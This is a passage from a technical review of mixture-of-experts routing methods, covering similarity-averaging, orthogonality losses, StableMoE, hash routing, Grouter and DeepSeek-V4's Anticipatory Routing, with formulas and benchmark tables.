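4. Select the $k$ experts with the highest averages, and rescale the averages to get the gate weights.
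5. Run the selected experts on token $t$'s own hidden state.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$m_{tu} = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot x_u/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{x_t \cdot x_v/\tau}}, \qquad \bar p_{t,i} = \sum_u m_{tu}\, p_{u,i}$$

A lower temperature $\tau$ puts more of the average's weight on the tokens with the highest dot products. The main experiments use $\tau = 1$.

Suppose a text has three tokens, "red", "scarlet" and "crimson", and a layer has two experts, A and B, with one active. The hidden state of "crimson" has a dot product of 2.0 with itself, 1.5 with "scarlet" and 1.0 with "red":

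| Token | Own probability of A | Own probability of B | Weight in the average for "crimson" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| scarlet | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| crimson | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

An ordinary router selects expert B for "crimson" by a gap of 0.02. The averaged probabilities are 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B, so a router that uses them selects A by a gap of 0.22. If a training step then raises the token's own probability of A from 0.49 to 0.51, the ordinary router switches from B to A, while the averaging router still selects A.

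Averaging can also narrow the gap between two experts' probabilities. If "red" has dot products of 2.0 with itself, 1.5 with "scarlet" and 1.0 with "crimson", its probability for expert A falls from 0.80 to 0.71, and the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.42.

### What the entropy proof covers

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that averaging lowers the entropy of the router's probabilities, but only under conditions that the method doesn't meet in practice. One is that the average includes only tokens whose entropy is no higher than that of the token being routed, whereas the actual method averages over the whole text. In the example, both other tokens have higher entropy than "red", and averaging raises its entropy from 0.50 to 0.60.

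The other condition is that $\tau$ approaches zero. For other temperatures, the proof gives only an upper limit, with $H$ for entropy:

$$H(\bar p_t) \le \sum_u m_{tu} H(p_u) + H(m_t)$$

For "crimson", the upper bound is 1.65, but the entropy of two experts can never exceed 0.69. The last term disappears as $\tau$ approaches zero, because all the weight then goes to a single token. If all hidden states have the same length, that token is $t$ itself. The method then becomes the ordinary router, and both sides of the inequality equal the ordinary router's entropy.

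The measurements support the claim better than the proof does. In the trained language models, average entropy was lower than the ordinary router's in every layer. But when several experts are active, low entropy does not guarantee a wide gap between the scores of the last expert selected and the first one left out.

### Reusing the attention weights

Attention-aware routing takes its weights from the attention step that precedes the experts. Attention has several heads, each with its own table of how much every token draws on every other. The method uses the head whose weights are the most concentrated on average. If $a_{tu}$ is that head's weight, the new weight is

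$$\tilde a_{tu} = \frac{a_{tu}\,\ell_{tu}}{\sum_v a_{tv}\,\ell_{tv}}, \qquad \ell_{tu} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - V z_u\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z_u$ is token $u$'s vector before attention, $V$ is the matrix that the head applies to it, and $\sigma$ is a constant. The factor $\ell_{tu}$ is large when the head's contribution from token $u$ resembles the hidden state that reaches the router. The router then averages probabilities as before, with $\tilde a_{tu}$ in place of $m_{tu}$.

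Attention sometimes links tokens that aren't similar. A head may connect "it" to "engine", or always attend to the previous word. The method then makes related tokens, rather than similar ones, more likely to share experts.

### Later tokens and long texts

Similarity-aware routing may have the same problem with later tokens as expert-choice routing and Soft MoE, because its formula sums over the whole text and Nguyen and colleagues describe no mask to exclude later tokens. If the example text is "crimson, scarlet, red", the router selects A for "crimson" in training, when the sum includes the two later words. During generation, those words don't exist yet when "crimson" is routed, so the router selects B. The sum can also leak information about later tokens during training. Setting the weights of later tokens to zero and rescaling the rest would solve both problems.

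The attention-aware version gets this restriction from the language model's attention, which already gives later tokens zero weight. However, if the program picks the most concentrated head separately for each text, later tokens can affect which head it picks. Fixing the head in advance avoids this.

Similarity-aware routing increased the computation of a forward pass by 4.8% and its memory use by 0.8% on texts of 512 tokens. The attention-aware version increased computation by 7.0% and memory use by 6.0%. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, from about 262,000 per layer at 512 tokens to 10 billion at 100,000. In a model with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comparing one new token with 100,000 earlier ones would take about 717 million multiplications per layer, while the seven experts that process the token use only about 460 million. The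 program would also have to store the earlier tokens' hidden states and probabilities.

Rodriguez and Mendoza (2025) make a similar diagnosis in *LogitRouter*, calling the problem myopic routing, and propose a version that respects token order. Their router learns which earlier tokens matter and adds a transformed average of those tokens' router scores to the current token's scores. Because training determines the transformation, the router can also learn to send similar tokens to different experts. The added term starts at zero, so installing the router in a trained model does not initially change the model's behaviour. They tested it on two versions of OLMoE, training only the routers, and describe the evidence as preliminary.

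### Results on text and images

Both methods lowered test perplexity on WikiText-103 in Nguyen and colleagues' main language model, with 215 million parameters and two active experts, and in other settings:

| Layers | Experts | Active | Ordinary | Similarity-aware | Attention-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 1 | 40.75 | 39.18 | 39.35 |
| 6 | 16 | 2 | 34.84 | 32.03 | 32.23 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 34.92 | 33.81 | 33.28 |
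| 6 | 32 | 2 | 33.41 | 31.62 | 31.85 |
| 12 | 16 | 2 | 30.38 | 28.34 | 28.69 |

The 12-layer model has 388 million parameters. The results include no measure of variation between runs, but the improvement appears in every setting. If the similarity-aware version used no mask, leakage from later tokens could have helped it. Leakage probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the attention-aware version improved almost as much.

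Both methods also reduced the share of tokens that changed experts between the last two epochs in every layer of the main model. With the ordinary router, that share was 10% to 33%. This is direct evidence that both methods make routing steadier during training, though only in a small model.

Replacing random words with "AAA" raised perplexity by 25% to 43.59 in the ordinary model, by 25% to 39.92 in the similarity-aware model and by 27% to 40.91 in the attention-aware model. The models with the new routers therefore predict both the original and the altered text better, but their perplexity rises by at least as large a percentage when words are replaced.

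The evidence of robustness is somewhat better for images. In an eight-layer model, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 72.71% to 73.21% with similarity-aware routing and 73.33% with attention-aware routing. Accuracy rose more on corrupted versions of the images, from 48.72% to 50.45% and 50.85% respectively. The paper gives this model's size as 297 million parameters in one place and 60 million in another.

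### Keeping the router's vectors at right angles

SimBal, a method from Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, leaves tokens independent and changes the router's weights instead. It replaces the usual balancing loss with

$$L_{\text{SimBal}} = 0.1\,\lVert WW^{\top} - I \rVert_1$$

where $W$ has one row per expert. The loss is zero when every row has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Omi and colleagues argue that such a router preserves the angles between tokens, so similar tokens get similar scores.

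This is exactly true only for the part of a hidden state that lies along the router's rows. The larger model has 32 experts and 1,536 numbers per hidden state, so most directions have no effect on the scores. The loss still guarantees that two score vectors are never further apart than the hidden states that produced them. It also makes the margin $\gamma$ easier to interpret, because the difference between any two rows has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the distance to the nearest boundary is always $\gamma/\sqrt{2}$. But it does not widen the margin, so two similar tokens can still be on opposite sides of a boundary.

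Omi and colleagues trained models with 627 million and 3.14 billion parameters. SimBal needed about 36% fewer training tokens to reach the final loss of a model with the usual balancing loss (12.7 billion instead of 19.9 billion for the smaller model). In the larger model, final perplexity fell from 8.517 to 8.304. An additional comparison on the smaller model shows that most of the gain may come from removing the balancing loss:

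| Balancing method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 14.086 |
| SimBal | 13.685 |
| Selection bias, softmax | 13.708 |
| Selection bias, sigmoid | 13.618 |
| Selection bias and SimBal, softmax | 13.695 |
| Selection bias and balancing loss, softmax | 14.154 |

A selection bias alone did nearly as well as SimBal when it used softmax, and slightly better than SimBal when it used a sigmoid. However, SimBal spread each text's tokens over more experts. Nearly every expert received at least one token per text with SimBal, compared with about half with the softmax bias and 38% with the sigmoid bias. This measure doesn't show whether the experts' loads were equal. SimBal's loss doesn't count tokens, so it cannot guarantee equal loads. *Function Over Form* (2026) found that an orthogonality loss on a model's weights produced very distinct experts but a severely skewed load.

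To measure redundancy, Omi and colleagues run all the experts on the same tokens and average the cosine similarity of their outputs over every pair:

$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(E_i(x),\,E_j(x)\big)$$

Omi and colleagues average this over tokens and report the layer with the lowest value. With SimBal, that value fell from 0.0255 to 0.0044 in the smaller model and from 0.0241 to 0.0028 in the larger one. But a cosine of 0.0255 is an angle of 88.5 degrees, so the outputs in that layer were nearly at right angles even without SimBal. The researchers also infer from how redundancy changes during training that SimBal makes routing steadier, but they did not count how often tokens switched experts.

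In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025) later found only limited gains from a similar loss. They attribute this to the router's rows already being nearly at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of 0.15, though that is about seven times the value for random vectors of the same size. They also kept the usual balancing loss, so their experiment does not test SimBal as a replacement for it. Baidu used a router orthogonality loss in a production model, according to its model card, *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT*, but the card does not report the loss's separate effect.

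Balancing may already push experts' routing weights apart. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) tested a router with a separate matrix for each expert. The average cosine similarity between these matrices was −0.026 with a balancing penalty and −0.004 without it. The effect was small, since the lowest possible average for eight experts is −0.143.

### Matching the router to the experts

Lv and colleagues see a different problem in ordinary routers: nothing explicitly ties an expert's router row to what the expert can do. They treat each row as the centre of a cluster of tokens that the expert should handle. *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts* (Nielsen, Teo and colleagues, 2025) also describes the router as learning clusters in the input.

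The expert-router coupling loss tests every expert on every router row. The program first multiplies each number in row $w_i$ by a random factor close to 1, which gives a noisy copy $\tilde w_i$ that stands in for the expert's tokens. It limits the noise to keep the copy closer to its own row than to any other. Then it feeds the copy to the first matrix $G_j$ of each expert $j$ and measures the length of the result:

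$$M_{ij} = \lVert \tilde w_i\, G_j \rVert$$

The loss applies whenever $M_{ij}$ or $M_{ji}$ exceeds $\alpha M_{ii}$:

$$L_{\text{ERC}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\Big[\max(M_{ij}-\alpha M_{ii},\,0)+\max(M_{ji}-\alpha M_{ii},\,0)\Big]$$

Suppose expert 1 responds to its own row with a strength of 5 and expert 2 responds to the same row with a strength of 6. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss penalises the difference of 1, and training either strengthens expert 1's response or weakens expert 2's. The loss also penalises an expert for responding more strongly to another expert's row than to its own.

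Coupling improved accuracy in models with 3 and 15 billion parameters. In the larger model, the MMLU score, which measures general knowledge, rose from 63.5% to 64.6%, and the score on the trivia test TriviaQA rose from 47.2% to 49.1%. The loss added 0.2% to 0.8% overhead during training, because it uses $N^2$ measurements however many tokens are in the batch, and it added none when the model was used. In the smaller model, removing the noise greatly reduced the benefit.

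An alternative called Autonomy-of-Experts removes the router. Every expert starts to process each token, and only the $k$ experts with the strongest responses continue. This method scored higher than the coupling loss in the 3-billion-parameter model, but it took 1.6 times as long to train as an ordinary model and needed too many resources to train at 15 billion parameters.

Ordinary routers are already partly linked to their experts, however. In three trained models, *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* found that higher router scores went with stronger responses inside the experts, although the model computes the two independently. The coupling loss therefore probably strengthens an existing relationship. Lv and colleagues tested quality and specialisation, but not whether tokens keep their experts when the input changes.

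*Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) adds one loss to make the experts' outputs more distinct and another to make the router's scores more varied. More varied scores do not necessarily make routing steadier, since doubling every score increases the variation without changing which experts any token selects.

### Copying the routing of successful examples

RoMA, the method of Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, compares whole questions instead of tokens. A separate model finds training questions similar to question $i$, and the program keeps only those that the mixture-of-experts model answered correctly. Fine-tuning then adds the penalty

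$$\lambda\sum_j a_{ij}\,\lVert g_i - g_j\rVert^2$$

to the prediction loss. Here $a_{ij}$ is larger for more similar questions, and $g_i$ lists the gate weights for question $i$. Training changes only the routers, and using the finished model costs no more than before.

On MMLU, RoMA raised DeepSeekMoE's accuracy from 46.2% to 56.8% and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 74.2% to 78.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of DeepSeekMoE's routers reached 49.3%, so further router training alone doesn't explain most of the gain from RoMA. After RoMA training, similar questions had more similar gate weights, but this doesn't show that a small edit to a question would leave its experts unchanged.

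### Similar tokens that need different experts

Tokens with similar hidden states can still need different processing. In a financial report, for example, "rose" and "fell" appear in similar contexts, so their hidden states may be close even though their meanings are opposite. If one expert handles gains better and another handles losses better, averaging their routing could override a correct choice. The harm from sharing an expert is limited, because the expert still processes each token's own hidden state and can produce different outputs for the two words.

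Temperature tests by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that averaging too widely reduces its benefit. Test perplexity was 34.84 with the ordinary router, 34.01 at $\tau = 0.1$, 32.03 at 1, 32.88 at 2 and 33.83 at about 19. The widest averaging lost most of the improvement but still did better than the ordinary router. The best temperature is uncertain, because 2 did slightly better than 1 on the validation text. The study did not examine individual tokens whose experts changed.

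The result also depends on how a method measures similarity. *Routing by Analogy* (2026) assigns experts by comparing a token with stored examples. Comparing hidden states by distance worked at least as well as comparing only their directions, which suggests that their length can contain useful information. Similarity-aware routing uses plain dot products, which depend on length in a less helpful way. If another token's hidden state points in the same direction as the current token's but is 1.5 times as long, it gets more weight in the average than the current token's own hidden state.

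Falke and colleagues tested the objection more directly in their eight-language models. They reserved four of the 32 experts for each language and varied the share of tokens that had to use their own language's experts. Forcing all tokens to do so gave a higher loss than letting the router learn freely. The loss was lowest when they forced only about half the tokens, those that a classifier could most confidently assign to a language, and let the router choose for the rest. Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, so the language of the surrounding text is a poor guide to which experts they need.

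## Freezing or delaying the choice of experts during training

Routers that average over similar tokens or keep their weight rows orthogonal still learn until training ends, so a token can change experts at any step. Fixing each token's experts early in training, or before it starts, is a more direct remedy for routing fluctuation.

### How late tokens change experts

In 2022, Dai and colleagues measured how long tokens keep changing experts. They trained a language model with a BASE layer, which sends each token to one expert, for 60,000 steps. Every 500 steps, they recorded the expert of each token in a validation set. They then found the last check at which a token's expert differed from its final one:

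| Share of training completed | Tokens that still changed experts afterwards |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40.9% |
| 50% | 29.1% |
| 80% | 15.4% |

This measure does not distinguish a token that leaves its final expert once, late in training, from one that moves among many experts throughout. BASE layers may also change a token's expert more often than plain top-k routing does, because their auction can move a token when only other tokens' scores have changed.

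Training an expert on a token is probably only partly wasted if the token later moves to another expert, although Dai and colleagues considered it wasted. If "butter" moves from expert 12 to expert 40, what expert 12 learned from "butter" may still help it process "margarine". Dai and colleagues' argument is also weaker for current models with many active experts, because when one of a token's eight experts changes, the other seven still use what they learned about the token.

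### StableMoE's two stages

StableMoE, the method that Dai and colleagues proposed, learns a router in the first tenth of training and then freezes a simplified copy of it. The first stage has four parts:

1. Score every expert with the usual dot product $s_{t,i} = w_i \cdot x_t$ and send the token to the expert with the highest score, $a_t$.
2. Multiply that expert's output by the sigmoid of its score, so that the prediction loss can train the router.
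3. Add a balancing loss.
4. Train a second, smaller router to predict $a_t$.

The small router doesn't read the hidden state. It has a vector $D$ of 50 numbers for each entry in the vocabulary and a vector $\hat w_i$ for each expert, and it learns by minimising

$$L_{\text{distill}} = -\sum_t \ln \frac{e^{\hat s_{t,a_t}}}{\sum_i e^{\hat s_{t,i}}}, \qquad \hat s_{t,i} = \hat w_i \cdot D(\text{token}_t)$$

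In the second stage, the small router stops learning and makes every choice of expert, for the rest of training and in the finished model. The gate weight still comes from the original score, so training can continue to adjust how strongly each chosen expert contributes. The balancing loss is no longer necessary.

The small router's only input is the token itself, so it sends "bank" to the same expert in a text about rivers and in one about savings. It is equivalent to a table that lists one expert for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. The learned table grouped tokens sensibly, with one expert receiving mostly adjectives, another mostly conjunctions, and another political nouns such as "government" and "state".

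### What StableMoE gained from freezing

StableMoE did better than three other routers that send each token to one expert. Each language model had one mixture-of-experts layer, with 32 experts in the smaller model and 64 in the larger one. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with human translations, so higher is better.

| Router | Test perplexity, smaller model | Test perplexity, larger model | Average BLEU, nine languages into English |
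|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 19.20 | 16.21 | 29.70 |
| BASE layer | 19.69 | 15.75 | 30.16 |
| Hash routing | 19.25 | 15.79 | 29.94 |
| StableMoE | 18.93 | 15.59 | 30.32 |

Dai and colleagues tested the effect of freezing by training StableMoE without its second stage, which raised validation perplexity from 19.28 to 19.48. Adding a frozen router to the BASE layer lowered its perplexity from 20.04 to 19.41.

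These comparisons change two things at once, however, because the frozen router also chooses by token instead of by hidden state. Choosing by token can help even without freezing. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021), Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the hidden state fed to a Switch Transformer's router with a learned vector for each token, and let the router keep learning. With 64 experts, perplexity fell from 23.65 to 23.43, or about 1%, as large a relative gain as StableMoE got from its second stage.

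StableMoE's other variants give a better idea of what freezing contributes. Dai and colleagues tried four small routers that read the surrounding text, and froze them after a quarter of training. Three reached a perplexity of 19.38 to 19.42, slightly better than the 19.48 without freezing, but the most complex did worse, at 19.65. Freezing may therefore help a little by itself, but the differences are small and come from single runs.

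### Hash routing

Hash routing never learns a router at all. Before training, Roller and colleagues assign every vocabulary entry to an expert in a fixed table:

$$h_t = E_{\text{hash}(\text{token}_t)}(x_t)$$

The table can be random, but a balanced one spreads the load better. To build it, the program goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent token and assigns each token to the expert with the lowest load so far. Suppose "the" occurs six times in a text, "of" four times, "and" three times and "river" once. With two experts, "the" goes to A and "of" to B. Then "and" goes to B and "river" to A, so each expert gets seven tokens. In real text, very common tokens still leave the load somewhat uneven.

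Hash routing has no sensitivity, fluctuation or mismatch, because hidden states, weights and rounding errors do not affect the choice of experts. In the earlier example of the missing apostrophe, the experts for "Tuesday" would stay the same. The drawback is that context cannot affect the choice either, though it still affects the output because the expert processes the token's hidden state.

In the experiments of Roller and colleagues, this simple table often did as well as a learned router or better:

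| Text | Vocabulary | Sparse layers × experts | Switch perplexity | Hash perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 8,008 | 1 × 16 | 24.00 | 24.01 |
| Reddit | 8,008 | 1 × 64 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit | 8,008 | 1 × 128 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit | 8,008 | 5 × 16 | 23.00 | 23.21 |
| Wikipedia | 8,008 | 1 × 16 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| Wikipedia | 267,739 | 1 × 16 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

Hashing had the clearest advantage when one layer had many experts. It did worse than the learned router when the model had five sparse layers or used the large vocabulary, in which most words are rare. In a model with 4.5 billion parameters, hashing had a lower perplexity than a BASE layer throughout training. The BASE model became mildly unstable late in training, which Roller and colleagues attribute to tokens changing experts.

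Similar tokens may do worse when they share an expert. Roller and colleagues got a perplexity of 23.90 when they grouped tokens with similar vectors and gave each group its own expert, but 23.17 when they spread each group over all the experts, about the same as with a random table. They suggest that separate experts can more easily learn the fine distinctions that similar tokens need. Uneven groups may also have overloaded some experts. StableMoE's table also grouped related tokens but did slightly better than hashing, so the harm may come from grouping by vector similarity instead of by what reduces the prediction loss.

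### Why DeepSeek-V4 uses hashing in its first layers

DeepSeek-V3 had dense feed-forward networks in its first few layers. DeepSeek-V4 has experts in every layer, and the first three layers choose them by hashing the token. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no reason for this design, but other experiments suggest two.

Learned routers balance the load worst in the earliest layers. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) trained 12-layer models with eight experts per layer and no balancing loss. With all three routers they examined, the first two layers spread tokens about as unevenly as if they used only two of the eight experts. They suggest that early hidden states are too similar to support a more varied choice of experts. Motif 3's routers also occasionally collapsed in early layers, which cannot happen with a fixed table.

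Hashing also gives up little in these layers, because early hidden states depend mainly on the token itself.

It is less clear whether early layers are a good place for experts. Roller and colleagues got the best results from hashing in later layers, although even the worst position matched a Switch Transformer. Dai and colleagues got a perplexity of 19.28 with experts in the middle of the model and 22.82 with experts before its first layer, which was only slightly better than a dense model's 23.02. But both experiments moved a model's only experts, whereas DeepSeek-V4 also has experts in every later layer.

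### Frozen random routers

A router can also have fixed weights and still respond to context. *Sparse MoE as the New Dropout* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SMoE-Dropout, in which the router keeps its random initial weights. It scores the hidden state in the usual way and picks the top $k$ experts, and $k$ grows steadily during training.

Random weights can still lead to useful choices because the rest of the model adapts to them. The scores are $s = Wx$, so the prediction loss sends the hidden state a gradient through the router:

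$$W^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}$$

Freezing the router's weights $W$ removes one of the two causes of fluctuation, but a token can still change experts during training because its hidden state changes. Training can adjust the earlier layers so that the hidden state moves towards the rows of $W$ that correspond to useful experts.

Chen and colleagues trained a four-layer model with a random router to predict text one character at a time. With all experts active, it needed 1.149 bits per character, compared with 1.162 for a dense model and 1.190 for a model with a learned router. This is a poor test of expert selection, because all the experts run. The comparison also disadvantages the learned router, because its model was trained with a fixed number of active experts. In a test with different numbers of experts, the learned router was effective with up to eight, and the random router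 did better with 16.

Mohamud and colleagues compare the routers more directly, with two of eight experts active in every model. HellaSwag and PIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense, and the scores are percentages.

| Model | HellaSwag | PIQA | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 33.3 | 63.0 | 33.6 |
| Learned router | 38.5 | 65.6 | 26.7 |
| Frozen random router | 38.9 | 65.9 | 27.0 |
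| New random scores in every pass | 32.8 | 59.6 | 34.6 |
| Part of the hidden state used as scores | 39.0 | 67.4 | 27.4 |

A frozen random router did about as well as a learned one, but choosing experts at random in every pass did worse than having no experts. Such a choice is neither consistent nor dependent on the token, so this result doesn't show which property matters more. Roller and colleagues assigned experts by a token's position in the text, which is consistent but unrelated to the token's meaning. Perplexity was 25.07, no better than a dense model's 24.90, so consistency is not enough and the choice also has to depend on the content.

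### Grouter's borrowed router

Grouter (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes its routing from an already trained model. It is a small Transformer with 60 million parameters that reads the text directly. It learned from 2.6 billion tokens of web text to reproduce the router probabilities of Qwen3-30B-A3B's first mixture-of-experts layer. The researchers chose the first layer because small changes in routing build up in later ones. One Grouter then chooses the experts for every layer of the new model.

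The new model may have a different number of experts from the 128 in each Qwen3 layer, so the researchers adjust Grouter in up to three ways:

- *Folding* reduces the number of experts. The program counts how often Grouter selects each pair of experts for the same token, groups those that it often selects together, and adds up their scores.
- *Expanding* adds experts. The program finds tokens for which no expert scores highly, sorts them into clusters, and creates a row for each cluster at right angles to the existing rows.
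- *Tuning* evens out the load. A balancing loss trains only Grouter's last layer, on about 50 million tokens of the new model's data.

After that, Grouter stays fixed. Since its choices don't depend on the new model's weights, the program can compute and store them before training, which takes 24 bytes per token with eight active experts. It can also place each text on the chips that hold most of the experts chosen for it. This increased training speed by 33.5% on one machine, 19.3% on two and 15.5% on four.

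In its main test, a model with 550 million parameters, Grouter reached the best baseline's final loss with 23.3% of the training data. The results on larger models were also striking. The baseline here is an ordinary router with a balancing loss and a z-loss:

| Parameters | Experts per layer | Training tokens | Baseline loss | Grouter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 32 | 30 billion | 3.346 | 2.940 |
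| 1 billion | 64 | 30 billion | 3.057 | 2.469 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 50 billion | 2.740 | 1.763 |
| 7 billion | 256 | 50 billion | 2.633 | 1.648 |

### How much of Grouter's gain comes from stable routing?

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the fall in loss corresponds to a drop in perplexity from about 15.5 to 5.8. Accuracy on six benchmarks rose by an average of only 2.8 points, surprisingly little for such a large drop in perplexity.

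Information about later tokens may explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues describe Grouter's attention as having a global receptive field, which normally includes the tokens that the model must predict. The choice of experts can then reveal information about those tokens. When Roller and colleagues hashed the true next token instead of the current one, perplexity fell from about 23 to 1.97, because the choice of expert narrowed the next token to about 125 of 8,008 vocabulary entries. The loss reduction in Grouter's 3-billion-parameter model is 1.4 bits per token, while a choice of eight experts from 128 can carry up to 40 bits.

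There is also evidence against such a leak. Grouter learned to imitate a router that sees only earlier tokens, so using later ones would have helped it little. In a short test on 10 billion tokens, the loss was 3.342 with a version of Grouter that used a decoder, a design that normally sees only earlier tokens, and 3.318 with the standard version. But the gap between Grouter and the baselines widened later in training, so this test may have ended too soon. Running the main experiments with later tokens masked would show whether there is a leak.

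Another experiment suggests that the source of the routing matters more than its stability. Xu and colleagues made a second Grouter from a model with only 550 million parameters and used it to train the 1-billion-parameter model. The result was about the same as with an ordinary router, even though the second Grouter's routing was as fixed as the first's, so freezing alone cannot have produced the large gains. Much of the benefit probably comes from what Qwen3 learned in a far longer training run. The researchers estimate that Grouter cuts the computation for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19% of the usual amount, but this leaves out the computation used to train Qwen3.

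Grouter also removed the spikes in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. Xu and colleagues attribute the spikes in other models to unstable routing, which occasionally gives experts unfamiliar tokens. Their hash-routing baseline is a counterexample, because its gradients still fluctuated strongly even though its tokens never changed experts. A learned router still set the baseline's gate weights, so changes in those weights may have contributed to the fluctuations.

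### Anticipatory Routing in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's Anticipatory Routing delays the choice of experts instead of freezing it. The company developed it because returning to an earlier checkpoint after a loss spike helped only temporarily, and the spikes came back. If $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights at step $t$, the layer computes

$$S = \mathrm{TopK}\big(s(\theta_{t-\Delta t}),\,k\big), \qquad h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x;\theta_t)$$

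The older weights determine which experts run, and the current weights determine what the experts compute. Keeping two copies of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in memory would be expensive, so the program makes the choices in advance. With a delay of ten steps, for example, it works as follows:

1. At step 100, the program loads the batch for step 110 early.
2. It runs that batch through the model with the weights of step 100 and stores only the selected experts.
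3. It continues ordinary training on the batches for steps 100 to 109.
4. At step 110, it processes the stored batch with the current weights, but sends each token to the experts it selected at step 100.

The additional pass through the model would normally add about a third to the computation of a training step. DeepSeek limited the added time to about 20% by running the pass while the chips exchange data. The program also uses Anticipatory Routing only when it detects a loss spike. It then returns to a slightly earlier state, switches the mode on for a while, and goes back to ordinary training. If the mode were active for 5% of the run, it would add about 1% to the total time.

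*DeepSeek-V4* describes the purpose of the delay as breaking a vicious cycle between routing and outliers, but offers no theory of why it works. In one plausible version of this cycle, an outlier changes a token's hidden state and sends the token to an unsuitable expert. That expert then gets a large update, which produces more outliers and changes routing again at the next step. With a delay, the update cannot affect the choice of experts until several steps later. This explanation is incomplete, because a delay can also make a feedback loop less stable.

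DeepSeek states that the technique prevented spikes without harming the model, but it publishes no figures comparing training with and without it, and does not give the length of the delay. Both DeepSeek-V4 models also used activation clamping throughout training, which limits one of the two intermediate values in each expert's feed-forward network to between −10 and 10 and caps the other at 10. DeepSeek found that clamping eliminated outliers and helped considerably, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the delay.

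Anticipatory Routing doesn't necessarily reduce fluctuation either. The choices at steps 110 and 111 come from the weights of steps 100 and 101, which differ about as much as the current weights do. A token can change experts just as often, only ten steps later. (Replaying recorded choices in reinforcement learning also separates the selection from the current weights, but its purpose is to make two programs agree.)

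### A fixed target or a router that can correct itself

The methods fix different parts of the choice:

| Method | Can a token in the same text change experts during training? | Does context affect the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash routing | No | No |
| StableMoE, second stage | No | No |
| Frozen random router | Yes, as hidden states change | Yes |
| Grouter | No | Yes |
| Anticipatory Routing | Yes, after a delay | Yes |

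A fixed choice gives each expert a steady set of tokens to learn from, but the hidden states it receives for those tokens still change as the earlier layers train.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows why stable expert selection matters more as training goes on. They randomised the router's choices at different points in a training run. The model tolerated this well after 1,000 steps, when the experts were still similar enough to replace one another, but later in training it caused loss spikes. This suggests that a router can correct its mistakes with little disruption early in training, but that later corrections disrupt the model more.

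That is a reason to learn the router first and then freeze it, as StableMoE does. Dai and colleagues found no benefit from waiting longer to freeze it. Perplexity was 19.28 when they froze the router after 10% of training, 19.34 after 25% and 19.41 after 50%. However, their router was only a table, which takes little time to learn. For routers that depend on context, the first tenth of training may not be enough. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a model that balanced its load too narrowly for the first tenth of training never fully caught up, even though its router could still learn and so had a chance to recover, which a frozen router would not have had.

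A frozen router also cannot adapt when the data changes. Without tuning, Grouter's load was severely uneven on the new model's training data. A selection bias like DeepSeek-V4's could even out the load without retraining the router, but it would bring back some fluctuation.

### Fixed routers in fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune a finished model, its experts have already specialised, so a poor fixed choice of experts can do more harm. The practical reason to consider a fixed choice is uneven load, because specialised data can concentrate tokens on a few experts. In *CIPHER-MoE*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that 10% of the experts in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek-V4 models, handled more than 88% of the routing workload on one such dataset.

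They compared ordinary routing with a fixed router that deals out experts in turn, like cards. For the token at position $t$, counting from zero, the $k$ experts are

$$1 + \big((tk + j) \bmod N\big), \qquad j = 0, \dots, k-1$$

With six active experts out of 256, the first token gets experts 1 to 6 and the second gets 7 to 12. The 43rd gets experts 253 to 256, then 1 and 2. The load is almost perfectly even, but the choice of experts depends only on a token's position.

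The researchers fine-tuned both DeepSeek-V4 models on optimisation problems, such as planning production at the lowest cost:

| Model and router | Seconds per step | NL4Opt | OptiBench | Bench4Opt, feasibility | Bench4Opt, operations research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, fixed | 28.30 | 88.93 | 66.17 | 70.93 | 48.73 |
| Flash, ordinary | 38.69 | 93.08 | 68.00 | 71.51 | 51.02 |
| Pro, fixed | 24.68 | 89.27 | 64.67 | 74.42 | 54.31 |
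| Pro, ordinary | Out of memory | – | – | – | – |

On the Flash model, the fixed router cut the time per step by 27% and lowered the four scores by an average of 2.2 points. On the Pro model, ordinary routing overloaded some chips so badly that they ran out of memory before completing the first step, so of the two, only the fixed router worked on that hardware. The proposed method keeps the ordinary top-k choice but limits how many tokens each expert accepts.

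This comparison shows the harm done by ignoring content, not by freezing. A developer could instead freeze the router learned in pre-training, which would keep sending tokens to experts that suit them. Roller and colleagues tried this when they fine-tuned a Switch Transformer on dialogue. Perplexity was 13.61 with the router's weights frozen and 13.67 when all the weights could change, so freezing did not worsen perplexity. Freezing would not have solved the memory problem on the Pro model, though, because a frozen router would still send most of the specialised tokens to the same few experts.

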